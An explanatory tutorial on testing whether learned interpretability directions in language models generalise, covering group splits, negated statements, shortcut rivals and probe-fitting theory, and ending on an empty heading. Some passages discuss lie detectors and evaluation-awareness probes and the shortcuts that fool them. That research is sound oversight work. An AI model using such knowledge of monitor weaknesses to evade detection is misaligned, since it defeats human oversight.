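# Testing learned interpretability directions on unseen entities, prompt templates and counterfactual combinations

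## Learned directions and why a random test split is not enough

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside trained neural networks. They often report that a direction in a model's internal space represents a concept, such as truth, geographic location or deception. They usually find the direction by fitting it to labelled examples. It may fit well because it tracks the concept, or because it tracks something else that was correlated with the concept in those examples. Either kind of direction can score equally well on more examples of the same sort, so researchers need test cases that differ from the training data in a known way to tell them apart.

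### From activations to a direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) focus mostly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. They record the activation at the final token of each statement. In this kind of model, an activation can depend only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the final token's activation can reflect the whole statement.

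A direction is a vector *w* in that same 4,096-dimensional space. Write *h*(*x*) for the activation on text *x*, and *μ* for the average activation over the training set. The projection score of *x* is then

*s*(*x*) = *w* · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*)

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. If *w* is a truth direction, true statements should get high scores and false ones low scores. A probe is a simple classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict a label from activations. A linear probe computes a projection score and nothing more elaborate, so training one yields a direction.

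The simplest method requires no training. It subtracts the mean activation of the false statements, *μ*₋, from the mean activation of the true ones, *μ*₊, to give the direction *θ* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋. Marks and Tegmark (2023) call this a mass-mean probe in *The Geometry of Truth*.

Logistic regression instead finds the *w* that makes σ(*s*(*x*)) the best estimate of the probability that *x* is true, where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) maps any score to between 0 and 1. The two methods can disagree even on clean data, because the difference of means estimates the feature's direction, while logistic regression estimates the best dividing line between the classes. Suppose the activations also vary with a second feature, such as the size of the city, whose direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts *w* to cancel the interference, which separates the training examples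 better but leaves *w* out of line with the truth direction. For two Gaussian (bell-shaped) classes with a common covariance matrix Σ, and unlimited data, Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression gives a multiple of Σ⁻¹*θ*.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace spanned by several directions. It swaps the subspace's contents between the model's runs on two different inputs and adjusts the subspace until the output changes as predicted. DAS therefore learns from the model's behaviour after a swap, whereas the other two methods use only the class of each activation.

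### AUROC on five examples

Zero may not be the right cut-off for a projection score, so many studies report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For example, three true statements might score 2.1, 0.8 and 0.3, and two false ones 0.5 and −1.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

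Chance level is an AUROC of 0.5. If every score changes sign, the same five examples give 1/6, or 0.17, and a direction that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0. A direction with an AUROC near 0 therefore separates true from false statements almost perfectly, but ranks them in reverse. AUROC also doesn't depend on the threshold. Adding 3 to all five scores leaves it at 0.83, but a rule that labels everything above zero as true now accepts both false statements. A direction can therefore keep its AUROC in a new setting and still be useless with the old threshold.

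### The city statements

Marks and Tegmark built a dataset from one template, "The city of [city] is in [country]." Each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China", for example, would not be true more often than the rest. Neither the city's name nor the country's name alone predicts whether a statement is true. They trained their probes on a random 80% of the statements and used the other 20% for tests on the same dataset.

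Many datasets repeat their material more than this one does. A slightly larger, imaginary version illustrates the problem this causes. It has 2,000 statements, made from 200 cities, one true and one false claim about each, and five wordings of every claim, such as "The city of Paris is in France", "Paris is a city in France" and "Anyone who visits Paris is in France". The entity is the thing a statement is about, here the city. The template is the fixed wording into which the names go.

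A random split puts 1,600 of these statements in the training set and 400 in the test set, regardless of city or wording. Suppose "Paris is a city in France" lands in the test set. The chance that the claim's four other wordings all land there too is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. So the training set has a 99.8% chance of including the same claim in at least one other wording, with the correct label. It also includes about 320 statements in each of the five wordings.

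This matters because a linear probe can memorise the labels of individual claims. The dataset has 400 distinct claims, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. If the activations for the 400 claims are linearly independent, a probe can fit any labelling of them, even a random one. If the five wordings of a claim also produce similar activations, the probe will label the test copies correctly too. It would then score close to 1.0 even if its direction had nothing to do with truth. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, raise the same concern about their linear probes for latitude and longitude, which have between 4,096 and 8,192 parameters for each coordinate.

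The amount this inflates real scores varies widely. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests a small nonlinear probe that predicts from a Llama model's activations whether its answer is correct. The dataset, ScientistQA, contains several questions about each person. The probe's AUROC was 0.765 when all of a person's questions were on the same side of the split, and 0.904 when the questions were divided at random. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper's text gives 0.730 where its table gives 0.765, and because one run used cross-validation and the other a single held-out set. The probe on raw activations benefited from having seen the same people in training, but a second detector, which works mainly by removing keywords from the question and recording how the model's preference between answers shifts, changed by only about a point in a similar comparison.

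Leakage can also lower a score. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe on pairs of nearly identical texts, one that contradicts information stored in the model and one that does not. A random split of the rows often put one text in the training set and its partner, with the opposite label, in the test set. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and rose to 56% when Yen kept each pair on the same side of the split. A random split of the city statements would push the score both up and down, because a test sentence about Paris has up to four copies in training with the same label and up to five near-copies that name the wrong country and have the opposite label.

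A leak between training and test data sometimes has little effect on the score. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports probes that explain a median 98.6% of the variance in their target under a random split and 97.6% on sequences not used to fit them, although one of the processes behaved differently under the stricter split. *PRISM* (2026) examines the released code for a published probe of test awareness (signs in a model's reasoning that it suspects a test) and finds that 676 of 1,370 test examples were paired with an example in the training set. A classifier given only the words of the same sentences scored 96.5% on that split and 96.0% once it was repaired, so the leak raised its score by half a percentage point. Researchers can't tell from a random-split score alone whether a leak has raised it a little or a lot.

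### Group splits and new combinations

The remedy is a group split, which keeps all examples that share an entity, or all that share a template, on the same side. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a split of each kind. Its Entity setting divides the cities (or people, or verbs) 50/25/25 into training, development and test portions and uses the same templates in all three. Its Context setting divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same. In the running example, one can hold out 40 of the 200 cities or one of the five wordings. Either choice gives 1,600 training and 400 test statements, the same as the random split, so a lower score than on the random split cannot come from having less data.

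| Division of the statements | Cities in the test set | Wording in the test set | Combination of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1,600 and 400 | seen | seen | seen |
| By city, 160 and 40 cities | new | seen | seen |
| By template, 4 and 1 wordings | seen | new | seen |
| Train on all 2,000, test on versions with "not" | seen | partly new | new |

Which group to hold out depends on what the probe might have learned. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a latitude probe could consist only of a feature for each country, weighted by that country's latitude. It would place an unseen French city in the middle of France, which is roughly right. Holding out whole countries might expose this, but holding out individual cities would not.

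No split of the 2,000 statements can produce the test in the last row of the table. Each of those statements is true exactly when its city and country belong together, so a direction for "these two names go together" would pass every split, whether by city, template or both. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false even though its names belong together, so truth and "these two names go together" give it opposite labels. This is a counterfactual combination, meaning a pair of attribute values that never occurred together in training.

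Poulis and colleagues ran this test with the original city statements and their negations. From layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct onwards, a probe trained on the affirmative statements was nearly perfect on its own test set. On the negated statements, the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, and it worked on both kinds only from the middle layers on. The negated statements also had new wording, but if that were the only problem, the AUROC should be around 0.5, so the complete reversal fits a direction for association much better.

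Lie-detection data can have the same gap. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a dataset in which every false answer came with a system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation) that set up a persona with false beliefs, and no true answer did. A probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. The fix was to include true answers under the persona prompt too.

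### Readable, transferable, used

The sentence "this direction represents truth" can mean at least three things, and papers slide between them easily.

The weakest claim is that the concept is readable, meaning that some probe can predict it from the activations. A good score on test examples from the same setting as the training data supports this claim, provided the test set contains no near-copies of training examples. Even then, the probe may rely on a feature that is correlated with the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports a synthetic experiment in which probe accuracy rose with the strength of this correlation, even though the representation did not contain the concept.

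A stronger claim is that the same direction can be used to read the concept in new settings. To test this, a researcher fits the direction once, freezes it, and scores it on new entities, templates and combinations. Refitting the probe in each setting tests only whether the concept can be read there. Poulis and colleagues trained one set of probes on bare statements and another on the same statements inside the question "Is the following correct?". Both sets could read truth for simple facts about cities, but in the early and middle layers their directions were almost perpendicular.

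The strongest claim about a learned direction is that the model uses it, meaning that the activation's value along the direction affects what the model does next. No score on held-out data can establish this, however the examples are split. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes the disconnect between probe and model as one of the main limitations of probing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To test whether the model uses the direction, the researcher has to intervene by changing the activation along it and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises treating a probe result as a hypothesis to confirm with interventions.

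Probe accuracy can overstate or understate how much a model uses an activation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, replacing activations flipped the answer even at positions where probes recovered little. In language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds only a weak overlap between the features that a truthfulness probe weights most and those to which the model's output is most sensitive.

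Marks and Tegmark provide the cleanest comparison because they fitted two directions, one by logistic regression and one by difference of means, to the same city statements. They added each direction to a model's activations while it classified false statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 means that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77, although the two directions classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, they scored 0.55 and 0.58, so the advantage of the difference of means may not hold at every model size. The interventions also tested a topic that was not used to fit the directions. Testing whether a model uses a direction, like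 testing whether the direction can classify statements, requires such unseen cases, because an intervention that succeeds only on the training cities has the same weakness as a random split.

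## Stating the claim and listing its rivals

"This direction represents truth" is too vague to test because it leaves out the model, the kinds of statement and the score that would count against it. A testable version is that a direction fitted to affirmative city statements at layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then frozen, ranks true statements above false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.9 on new cities, new wordings and negated statements. This version is false, since Poulis and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements at that depth.

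The concept needs a definition too. Suppose a model plays a conspiracy theorist and writes that the Moon landing took place on a film set. The answer is false but agrees with the character's beliefs, so whether a probe should label it true depends on what "truth" means. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* defines a lie in advance as an answer that contradicts the default assistant's belief. The researchers check that belief by sampling five answers to each question under a plain assistant prompt.

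The next step is to list the rivals, which are other variables that could have produced the same or nearly the same training labels. A rival is a shortcut if the probe has learned it in place of the concept or alongside it. Papers often call a named rival a confounder.

### A working list

Eight rivals are worth checking for almost any direction:

- Entity identity. If the true statements came from one list of cities and the false ones from another, a probe could learn which list each city was on.
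- Spelling. A direction for the past tense, fitted to pairs such as "walk" and "walked", might track the ending "-ed". It would then miss "went" and accept "bed".
- Topic. A probe for test awareness could learn to recognise mathematics if only the test prompts contained any. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) guards against this by building its direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic.
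- Sentence polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. One of the probes in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) first projects activations onto a plane spanned by a truth direction and a polarity direction, to keep the two apart.
- Prompt format. Benchmark questions tend to be multiple-choice and users' requests free-form, so a probe for "this is an evaluation" may detect the layout.
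- System prompt. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All but 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test responses came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive, and the detector barely distinguished those 271 from truthful responses.
- Likelihood of the answer. Models usually assign true statements a higher probability than false ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reverses this by preceding a question with wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, which makes the false answer the likelier one.
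- Obedience to the instruction. Honest answers usually also comply with the prompt. The same paper separates the two by requesting the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and supplying the answers "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, and "[11]", which is obedient but wrong.

No such list is complete. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* adds a ninth rival, the belief of the character the model is playing, and tests it with Nora, a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13.

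### The label-agreement table

For each rival, the researcher writes down the label it would give every training example and counts how often that label matches the real one. If a rival has many possible values, such as the name of the city, the researcher assigns each value the most common real label among the training examples with that value. A rival that disagrees with the real label on every example is as dangerous as one that always agrees, because a probe can reverse its sign. The table should therefore give the share of agreements or the share of disagreements, whichever is larger.

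Here is the table for the 2,000 imaginary city statements (200 cities, 400 claims, five wordings of each). The counts are invented.

| Rival | Equals the label on | Share | Can the data separate it from truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1,000 | 50% | yes |
| Wording | 1,000 | 50% | yes |
| Country name longer than seven letters | 1,060 | 53% | yes |
| Country | 1,130 | 56.5% | yes |
| More probable than the matching statement with the other country | 1,880 | 94% | barely, on 120 statements |
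| Which of the 400 claims it is | 2,000 | 100% | no |
| The two names belong together | 2,000 | 100% | no |
| Topic, polarity, format, system prompt, instruction | constant | 50% | cannot act as a shortcut alone, but untested |

The evidence against the likelihood rival is weaker than its row suggests. If the 120 exceptions are all the statements about 12 obscure cities, the evidence comes from only those 12 cities, and a split by city could put most of them on one side of the split.

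Polarity (the last row) is constant, so it predicts nothing by itself. But because no statement is negated, the row for names that belong together reaches 100%. Every constant attribute creates a rival that matches the concept in the training setting and reverses outside it.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls complete agreement between two candidate labels perfect aliasing. Fitting a probe uses the activations and one column of labels, so if the columns for truth and a rival are identical, fitting a probe for either is the same calculation and gives the same weights. More data of the same kind won't distinguish them. In a game where the model should lie to some listeners, Jayabahu records four labels for every trial: the true bit, the answer the task prescribes, the letter that encodes this answer, and the answer the model prefers. The last label depends on the model's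 mistakes, as the likelihood row does in the city table, so researchers must recount such rows for each model.

Published figures on shortcuts are often not enough to fill in the table. *UNMASK* (2026) studies classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and finds that 83% of the pairs with a contrast between extreme words, such as "always" in one sentence and "never" in the other, are contradictions (a precision of 0.83). The agreement share also depends on how many contradictions lack this contrast, which precision doesn't measure.

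### Why fitting absorbs a rival that adds no accuracy

The 94% row matters because even the best probe can use likelihood, although truth predicts the label on all 2,000 statements and likelihood doesn't. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, by Kumar, Tan and Sharma, proves that a common kind of probe can rely on an imperfect predictor even when a perfect one is available.

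Their lemma concerns max-margin probes. When one linear probe classifies every training example correctly, many others usually do too. The max-margin probe is the one whose dividing line is farthest from its nearest examples. That distance is the margin, and those examples are the margin points. On such data, logistic regression without a penalty on the weights approaches the same direction if trained long enough, because its loss keeps falling as the scores grow.

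Suppose that an activation, centred at zero, consists of two separate blocks of numbers, *c* for the concept and *r* for everything else. The lemma has three conditions:

- The model is frozen, and the two blocks don't mix.
- A probe on *c* alone can classify every training example correctly.
- At the margin points of the best probe on *c* alone, some direction *u* in the other block also separates the two labels.

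The max-margin probe on the whole activation then gives nonzero weight to *r*.

The reason is geometric. Let *v* be the weights of the best probe on *c* alone, scaled so that the margin points score exactly 1 or −1, and write the label *y* as 1 or −1. Now tilt the probe by a small angle φ towards *u*, keeping its total length fixed. The score becomes

cos φ · (*v* · *c*) + ‖*v*‖ sin φ · (*u* · *r*)

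where ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v* and *u* has length 1. At a margin point, multiplying the score by the label gives cos φ + ‖*v*‖ sin φ · *b*, where *b* = *y*(*u* · *r*) is positive by the third condition. For small angles, cos φ falls short of 1 by only about φ²/2, while sin φ grows like φ itself. A tilt of 0.1 radians costs 0.005 and gains about 0.1 × ‖*v*‖*b*. However small ‖*v*‖*b* is, some tilt is small enough for the gain to exceed the cost. The other examples started further from the line, so a small enough tilt leaves them outside the old margin too. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin, although its accuracy was 100% before and is still 100%.

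The third condition depends only on the margin points, the few hardest examples. A rival can agree with the label on 50% of the whole dataset and still separate these points. If they are linearly independent in *r*, some direction in *r* separates them whatever their labels are, just as a probe could memorise the 400 claims. An agreement share of 50% therefore doesn't guarantee that logistic regression will give a rival no weight. The lemma also doesn't give the size of the unwanted weight, which could be negligible.

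The difference of means doesn't maximise a margin. If a rival takes the values *k* and −*k* along some direction and agrees with balanced labels on a share κ of the examples, it adds 2*k*(2κ − 1) to the difference between the class means. This is 88% of what a perfectly aliased rival would add when agreement is 94%, and zero when agreement is 50%. Balancing the data therefore removes a named rival from a difference of means more reliably than from logistic regression.

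### The experiments and the spuriousness score

Kumar and colleagues tested the lemma's consequences on three real datasets and an artificial one, using probes trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Each dataset had a main task and a second concept to probe for. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task was to spot contradictions and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". In one Twitter dataset, the task was to detect mentions of other users and the concept was the author's gender. In another, the task was to classify sentiment and the concept was the author's race. In the artificial text, the task was to spot number words and the concept was sentence length. The researchers varied κ, the share of examples on which the two labels agree.

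They started with a classifier for the main task, trained on examples with a single value of the concept so that it would not rely on the concept. They then applied null-space projection, which trains a probe for the concept, removes the probe's direction from the activations and repeats. If the probes had found only the concept, the classifier would have kept its accuracy. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance at every value of κ except 0.5. On both Twitter datasets, it fell below 60% when the labels were correlated. On the artificial text, it eventually fell to 50% at every κ they tried, and fell faster when κ was higher. MultiNLI gives the clearest evidence, because the classifier still worked after the same procedure when the labels were uncorrelated.

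These results also weaken the case for amnesic probing, which deletes a concept by null-space projection and treats a drop in performance as a sign that the model used it. Here, performance dropped in classifiers that had never used the concept.

To measure how far a probe relies on a rival, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score:

ψ = |1 − *A*/*A**|

*A* is the probe's accuracy on the examples where the rival and the label disagree. *A** is the accuracy, on the same examples, of a clean probe trained on data in which the rival takes only one value. If the probe is 60% accurate and the clean probe 90%, ψ is 0.33. In the artificial text, the researchers could also edit the rival directly and record how much a classifier's prediction changed. The correlation between ψ and this direct measure was 0.83 at one noise level and 0.95 at the other, though the reported p-values imply that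 each correlation was calculated from only about six data points.

The score is undefined for a perfectly aliased rival, since no example shows a disagreement. For the 94% row of the city table, it would be based on 120 statements, and a clean probe trained on the more probable statements would have only 60 false ones to learn from. The score takes an absolute value, so a probe that outperforms the clean one also gets a positive score.

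### Later results

The lemma generalises an argument from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020). In the original argument, using the shortcut for most examples and the real feature for the few exceptions takes smaller weights than using the real feature for everything. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) summarises a second mechanism from the 2020 paper: stopping after finitely many training steps also leaves some weight on the shortcut, even with enough data to remove the geometric effect.

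Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the unwanted weight can be large. They generated points with one coordinate equal to the label, a shortcut coordinate that matched the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and 298 coordinates of noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 points classified them all correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on new points, where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Using the first coordinate alone would have given 100% accuracy. The model had used the shortcut for most of the training points and the noise to fit the exceptions.

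Puli and colleagues also prove that a max-margin model relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature when the exceptions are few enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise coordinates. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples, and in their experiments it still happened with a penalty on large weights. A difference of means would also rely more on the shortcut here, because the class means differ by 16 along the shortcut and only 2 along the perfect feature.

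One proposed remedy is to train for equal margins on all examples. When there are fewer coordinates than examples, a linear model with exactly equal margins must use only the perfect feature. The proof assumes that this feature is noiseless, and a model's activations may not contain such a feature.

Evidence from trained networks is harder to interpret. *Probing the Probes* (2025) concludes that accurate probes often rely heavily on spurious correlations. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tested a newer erasure method, LEACE, which also failed to isolate its concepts completely. The paper could not determine whether the cause was correlated features or a nonlinear encoding of the concept. Incomplete erasure is therefore weak evidence that a probe picked up a correlated feature.

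### Hold out, cross or concede

Held-out data can rule out any rival explanation on the list that can't assign labels to the new cases. Splitting the data by city, for example, can rule out the explanation that the direction reflects memorised claims, but not that it detects names that belong together.

To test a rival explanation such as prompt format, the dataset must include every combination of the rival feature and the label. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for prompt format. A probe trained on benchmark questions and casual user requests classified 94.5% of user requests as evaluations once a model had rewritten them in benchmark format. Training on all four combinations of purpose and format reduced this error rate to 7.2%.

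An agreement table for the crossed data would still contain a row at 100%, for whether the prompt came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both sets of user requests did, and neither set of evaluation prompts did. The second probe could therefore have learned to recognise ShareGPT's subject matter, which could be tested with user requests from another source. The 16 matched pairs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* keep the topic constant, but the evaluation versions explicitly mention a benchmark or test, so this vocabulary remains a rival explanation.

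When researchers can't build the missing combination, they have to leave the rival explanation open and narrow their claim. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* discards every question that the default assistant answers wrongly, so the facts and the assistant's belief agree on all the remaining questions. Testing a probe on those questions can't show whether it tracks the facts or the belief, so the paper claims only to test for default belief. The narrower claim may be enough in practice, since *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* accepts that a correlated feature can be good enough if the correlation also holds where the probe will be used.

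## Holding out entities

The shortcuts that a hold-out rules out depend on what the test entities have in common with the training entities. If Lyon is held out, memorised labels for the training cities don't help classify it, but a feature for France can help if the training set contains other French cities.

| Test entities | Example | Shortcut this exposes | Shortcut that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
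| New names | Lyon, after training on Paris and Nice | a memorised label for each entity | membership of a group, such as a country |
| New groups | every place in France | a separate weight for each country | features that cross borders, such as language or climate |
| New kinds | lakes, after training on cities | a separate direction for each kind of entity | anything the kinds share, including their countries |

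RAVEL's split by entity tests new names. Tests lower in the table differ more from the training data, but passing one doesn't imply passing the one above it. For example, a probe for country membership would fail on an unseen country but still do well on unseen lakes.

The small nonlinear probe that Tong and colleagues trained on questions about scientists did worse on unseen scientists than under a random split, and worse still on new kinds of entity. A frozen version had an AUROC of 0.765 on unseen scientists and 0.677 on 849 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. This second drop is uncertain, because another table in the paper reports 0.73 on unseen scientists and 0.76 on the new kinds for the same kind of hidden-state features. The new questions may also have been easier, since the paper's keyword-removal detector rose from 0.902 to 0.931 on them. Tong and colleagues suspect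 that the model has better knowledge of famous athletes and buildings, but they didn't measure this.

### When a new name is not a new entity

Splitting by name works only if each entity has one name and each name belongs to one entity. Bombay and Mumbai are the same city, so a split that treats them as two can put one name in the training set and the other in the test set. Different entities also commonly share a name. Gurnee and Tegmark found 31 Washington Counties in the United States. They removed repeated county and city names, except where one place had at least twice the population of the next largest with the same name. Splitting by an identifier from a database such as Wikidata handles both problems better than splitting by name.

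Some entities have different names but belong to the same group. Gurnee and Tegmark put all the buildings of one New York complex, such as LaGuardia airport, on the same side of the split. They also kept all the works of one author, director or musician together, because the text they gave the model included the creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It".

Shared words are harder to remove. About a quarter of the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset contained a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They changed this to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the activation at the word "Iowa". But the model still processes "Iowa" before it reaches the final token, and the final activation can carry that information. Splitting by county leaves Iowa's other counties in the training set, so only holding out the whole state prevents the training and test sets from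 sharing the word. The New York names have the same problem even after grouping by complex. Garg (2026) found in *How High Is 0.6?* that spelling alone predicts their locations about as well as the activations do, plausibly because different complexes share borough names and numbers.

Even exact duplicates can end up in both the training and test sets. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) finds test series identical to training series in 17 of the 128 datasets in the UCR archive, a standard time-series collection. In one dataset, these duplicates make up 37% of the test set. Finding near-duplicates requires a measure of similarity. Criminals build many phishing websites from the same kit, and nobody has recorded which kit each site came from. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of phishing websites, therefore excludes every test page that was too similar to any training page.

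Researchers can also keep the similar items and report the score at each level of similarity. *Refnd* (2026) does this for biological sequences. A linear model's predictions correlated with the true values at about 0.60 on randomly chosen test sequences, but at only 0.45 on the 231 sequences that matched their nearest training neighbour at half of their positions or fewer. This drop was not visible in the average because most test sequences had close relatives in training.

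*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a similar check on activation probes, in which 68% of test cases shared a source rule with the training set. Removing those cases left the overall AUROC essentially unchanged (0.962 against 0.956). In one domain, foundational rights, AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.731, but only 31 of the 200 test cases remained there. When a test set is filtered afterwards, greater overlap leaves fewer clean cases for measuring its effect.

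### A map made of country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark's study of space and time is the best-known case in which researchers tested more than new names. They gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. From these activations they predicted latitude and longitude using ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They also built datasets of places in the United States and in New York City, and three datasets of dates: when historical figures died, when songs, films and books were released, and when news headlines were published.

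On the world dataset, the probe for Llama-2-70B reached an *R*² of 0.911 on unseen names. *R*² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The result could reflect a map inside the model or, as an alternative explanation that Gurnee and Tegmark raise, a probe that only adds up country features.

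Suppose the model has a separate direction *f*<sub>c</sub> for each country *c*, that these directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and that a place's activation contains only the direction of its own country. Then a researcher's probe could have the weights

*w* = Σ<sub>c</sub> latitude(*c*) · *f*<sub>c</sub>

For any French place, *w* · *f*<sub>France</sub> is the average latitude of France, about 46°. The probe learned this value from the training labels, since the activations contain no information about where France is.

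A high *R*² on unseen cities is not evidence against this rival explanation. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used the same dataset to calculate the *R*² from placing every location at the average coordinates of its true country. It was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the 0.88 obtained for both from the activations of Llama-2-7B.

Holding out a country does test the rival explanation. Ridge regression's weights are always a weighted sum of the training activations. If the training set has no French places, none of those activations contains *f*<sub>France</sub>, so *w* · *f*<sub>France</sub> = 0 and the probe predicts an average of the other countries' latitudes for every French place. With only Norway (61°), Kenya (0°) and Chile (−36°) in the training set, it would put both Lille and Marseille at about 8° north.

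Gurnee and Tegmark held out one block at a time in this way and measured the proximity error. For each held-out place, this is the fraction of entities whose predicted locations are closer to the place's true location than its own prediction is. A perfect prediction scores 0 and random predictions average 0.5. They chose this measure because an error of 500 km matters much more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. These are the results for Llama-2-70B, averaged over blocks:

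| Dataset | Block | Error with the block in training | Error with the block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error on unseen countries more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. The larger Llama-2-7B had almost the same errors (0.071 and 0.170).

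However, 0.5 is an easy baseline to beat, because a probe that had learned only country membership wouldn't guess at random. It would put every French city at the same average point, probably somewhere in northern or central Africa. Most European places, but few others, would have predictions closer to Paris than that point. About 30% of the places that Barenholtz assigned to the five main continents are in Europe, so this probe's error for France would be roughly 0.3. By this rough estimate, 0.164 is still evidence against pure country membership, but weaker evidence than if the baseline were 0.5. In New York, always guessing a point near the middle of the city might give an error as low as 0.433.

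The dates are much stronger evidence. If the probe could use only a separate feature for each century, it would have no basis for predicting dates in an unseen century, but the error for historical figures hardly changed. Features for overlapping periods could still explain the result, because the probe could learn their weights from the centuries before and after.

### Relative and absolute position

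Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted the predictions for held-out countries and states. The probe placed the points in the right relative position, judged by the angle between the true and predicted centres of each held-out area, but not in the right absolute position. They take this as "weak evidence" that the probe extracts features the model has learned explicitly, but memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into human ones.

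They found further support by fitting probes to only the few directions along which the activations vary most, which leaves much less room for memorisation. As they added directions, the rank correlation (how well the predicted order matches the true order) rose much faster than *R*², which also depends on the actual values. So a few directions were enough to predict the order, but the probe needed more to predict the coordinates accurately.

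Gurnee and Tegmark don't claim to have ruled out membership features entirely. The model could have a hierarchy of them that doesn't follow national borders. A feature confined to Provence would lose its weight in the probe when France is held out, but features for the Alps or for French-speaking regions would keep theirs, because Switzerland is still in the training set. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model's own coordinate system is a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place a combination of the nearest ones. A fine enough mesh of membership features would be hard to distinguish from a continuous map, and the difference may not matter for most uses.

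### New kinds of entity

A latitude probe could also be the sum of two unrelated directions, one for the latitudes of cities and another for the latitudes of natural landmarks. If the directions are perpendicular, a probe fitted only to cities would not work on landmarks. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by holding out each kind of entity in turn, except any kind that made up most of the dataset.

Holding out each kind of entity raised Llama-2-70B's proximity error only from 0.113 to 0.147 on the world dataset and left it at 0.149 for historical figures. The error rose from 0.266 to 0.322 for New York and from 0.144 to 0.219 for headlines. The errors with each kind included in training differ from those in the table above partly because this test leaves out the most common kinds. These results are evidence against completely separate directions for most of the data, but they don't test country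 membership, because the training set still contains other places in the same countries.

Songs, films and books were the exception. Their error rose from 0.159 to 0.271, although the rank correlation was still high, according to a footnote. Gurnee and Tegmark think the probe got the offset wrong because the different kinds of work are not spread evenly over the years. If the probe dated books from 1960, 1980 and 2000 to 1975, 1995 and 2015, for example, their order would be perfect but every date would be 15 years late. Such a shift does not affect rank correlation, but proximity error and *R*² penalise it.

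The offset doesn't weaken the claim that a direction orders works by date. But anyone who wants to read off the year or apply a fixed cut-off would have to correct the offset with some labelled examples of the new kind.

### Retests since 2023

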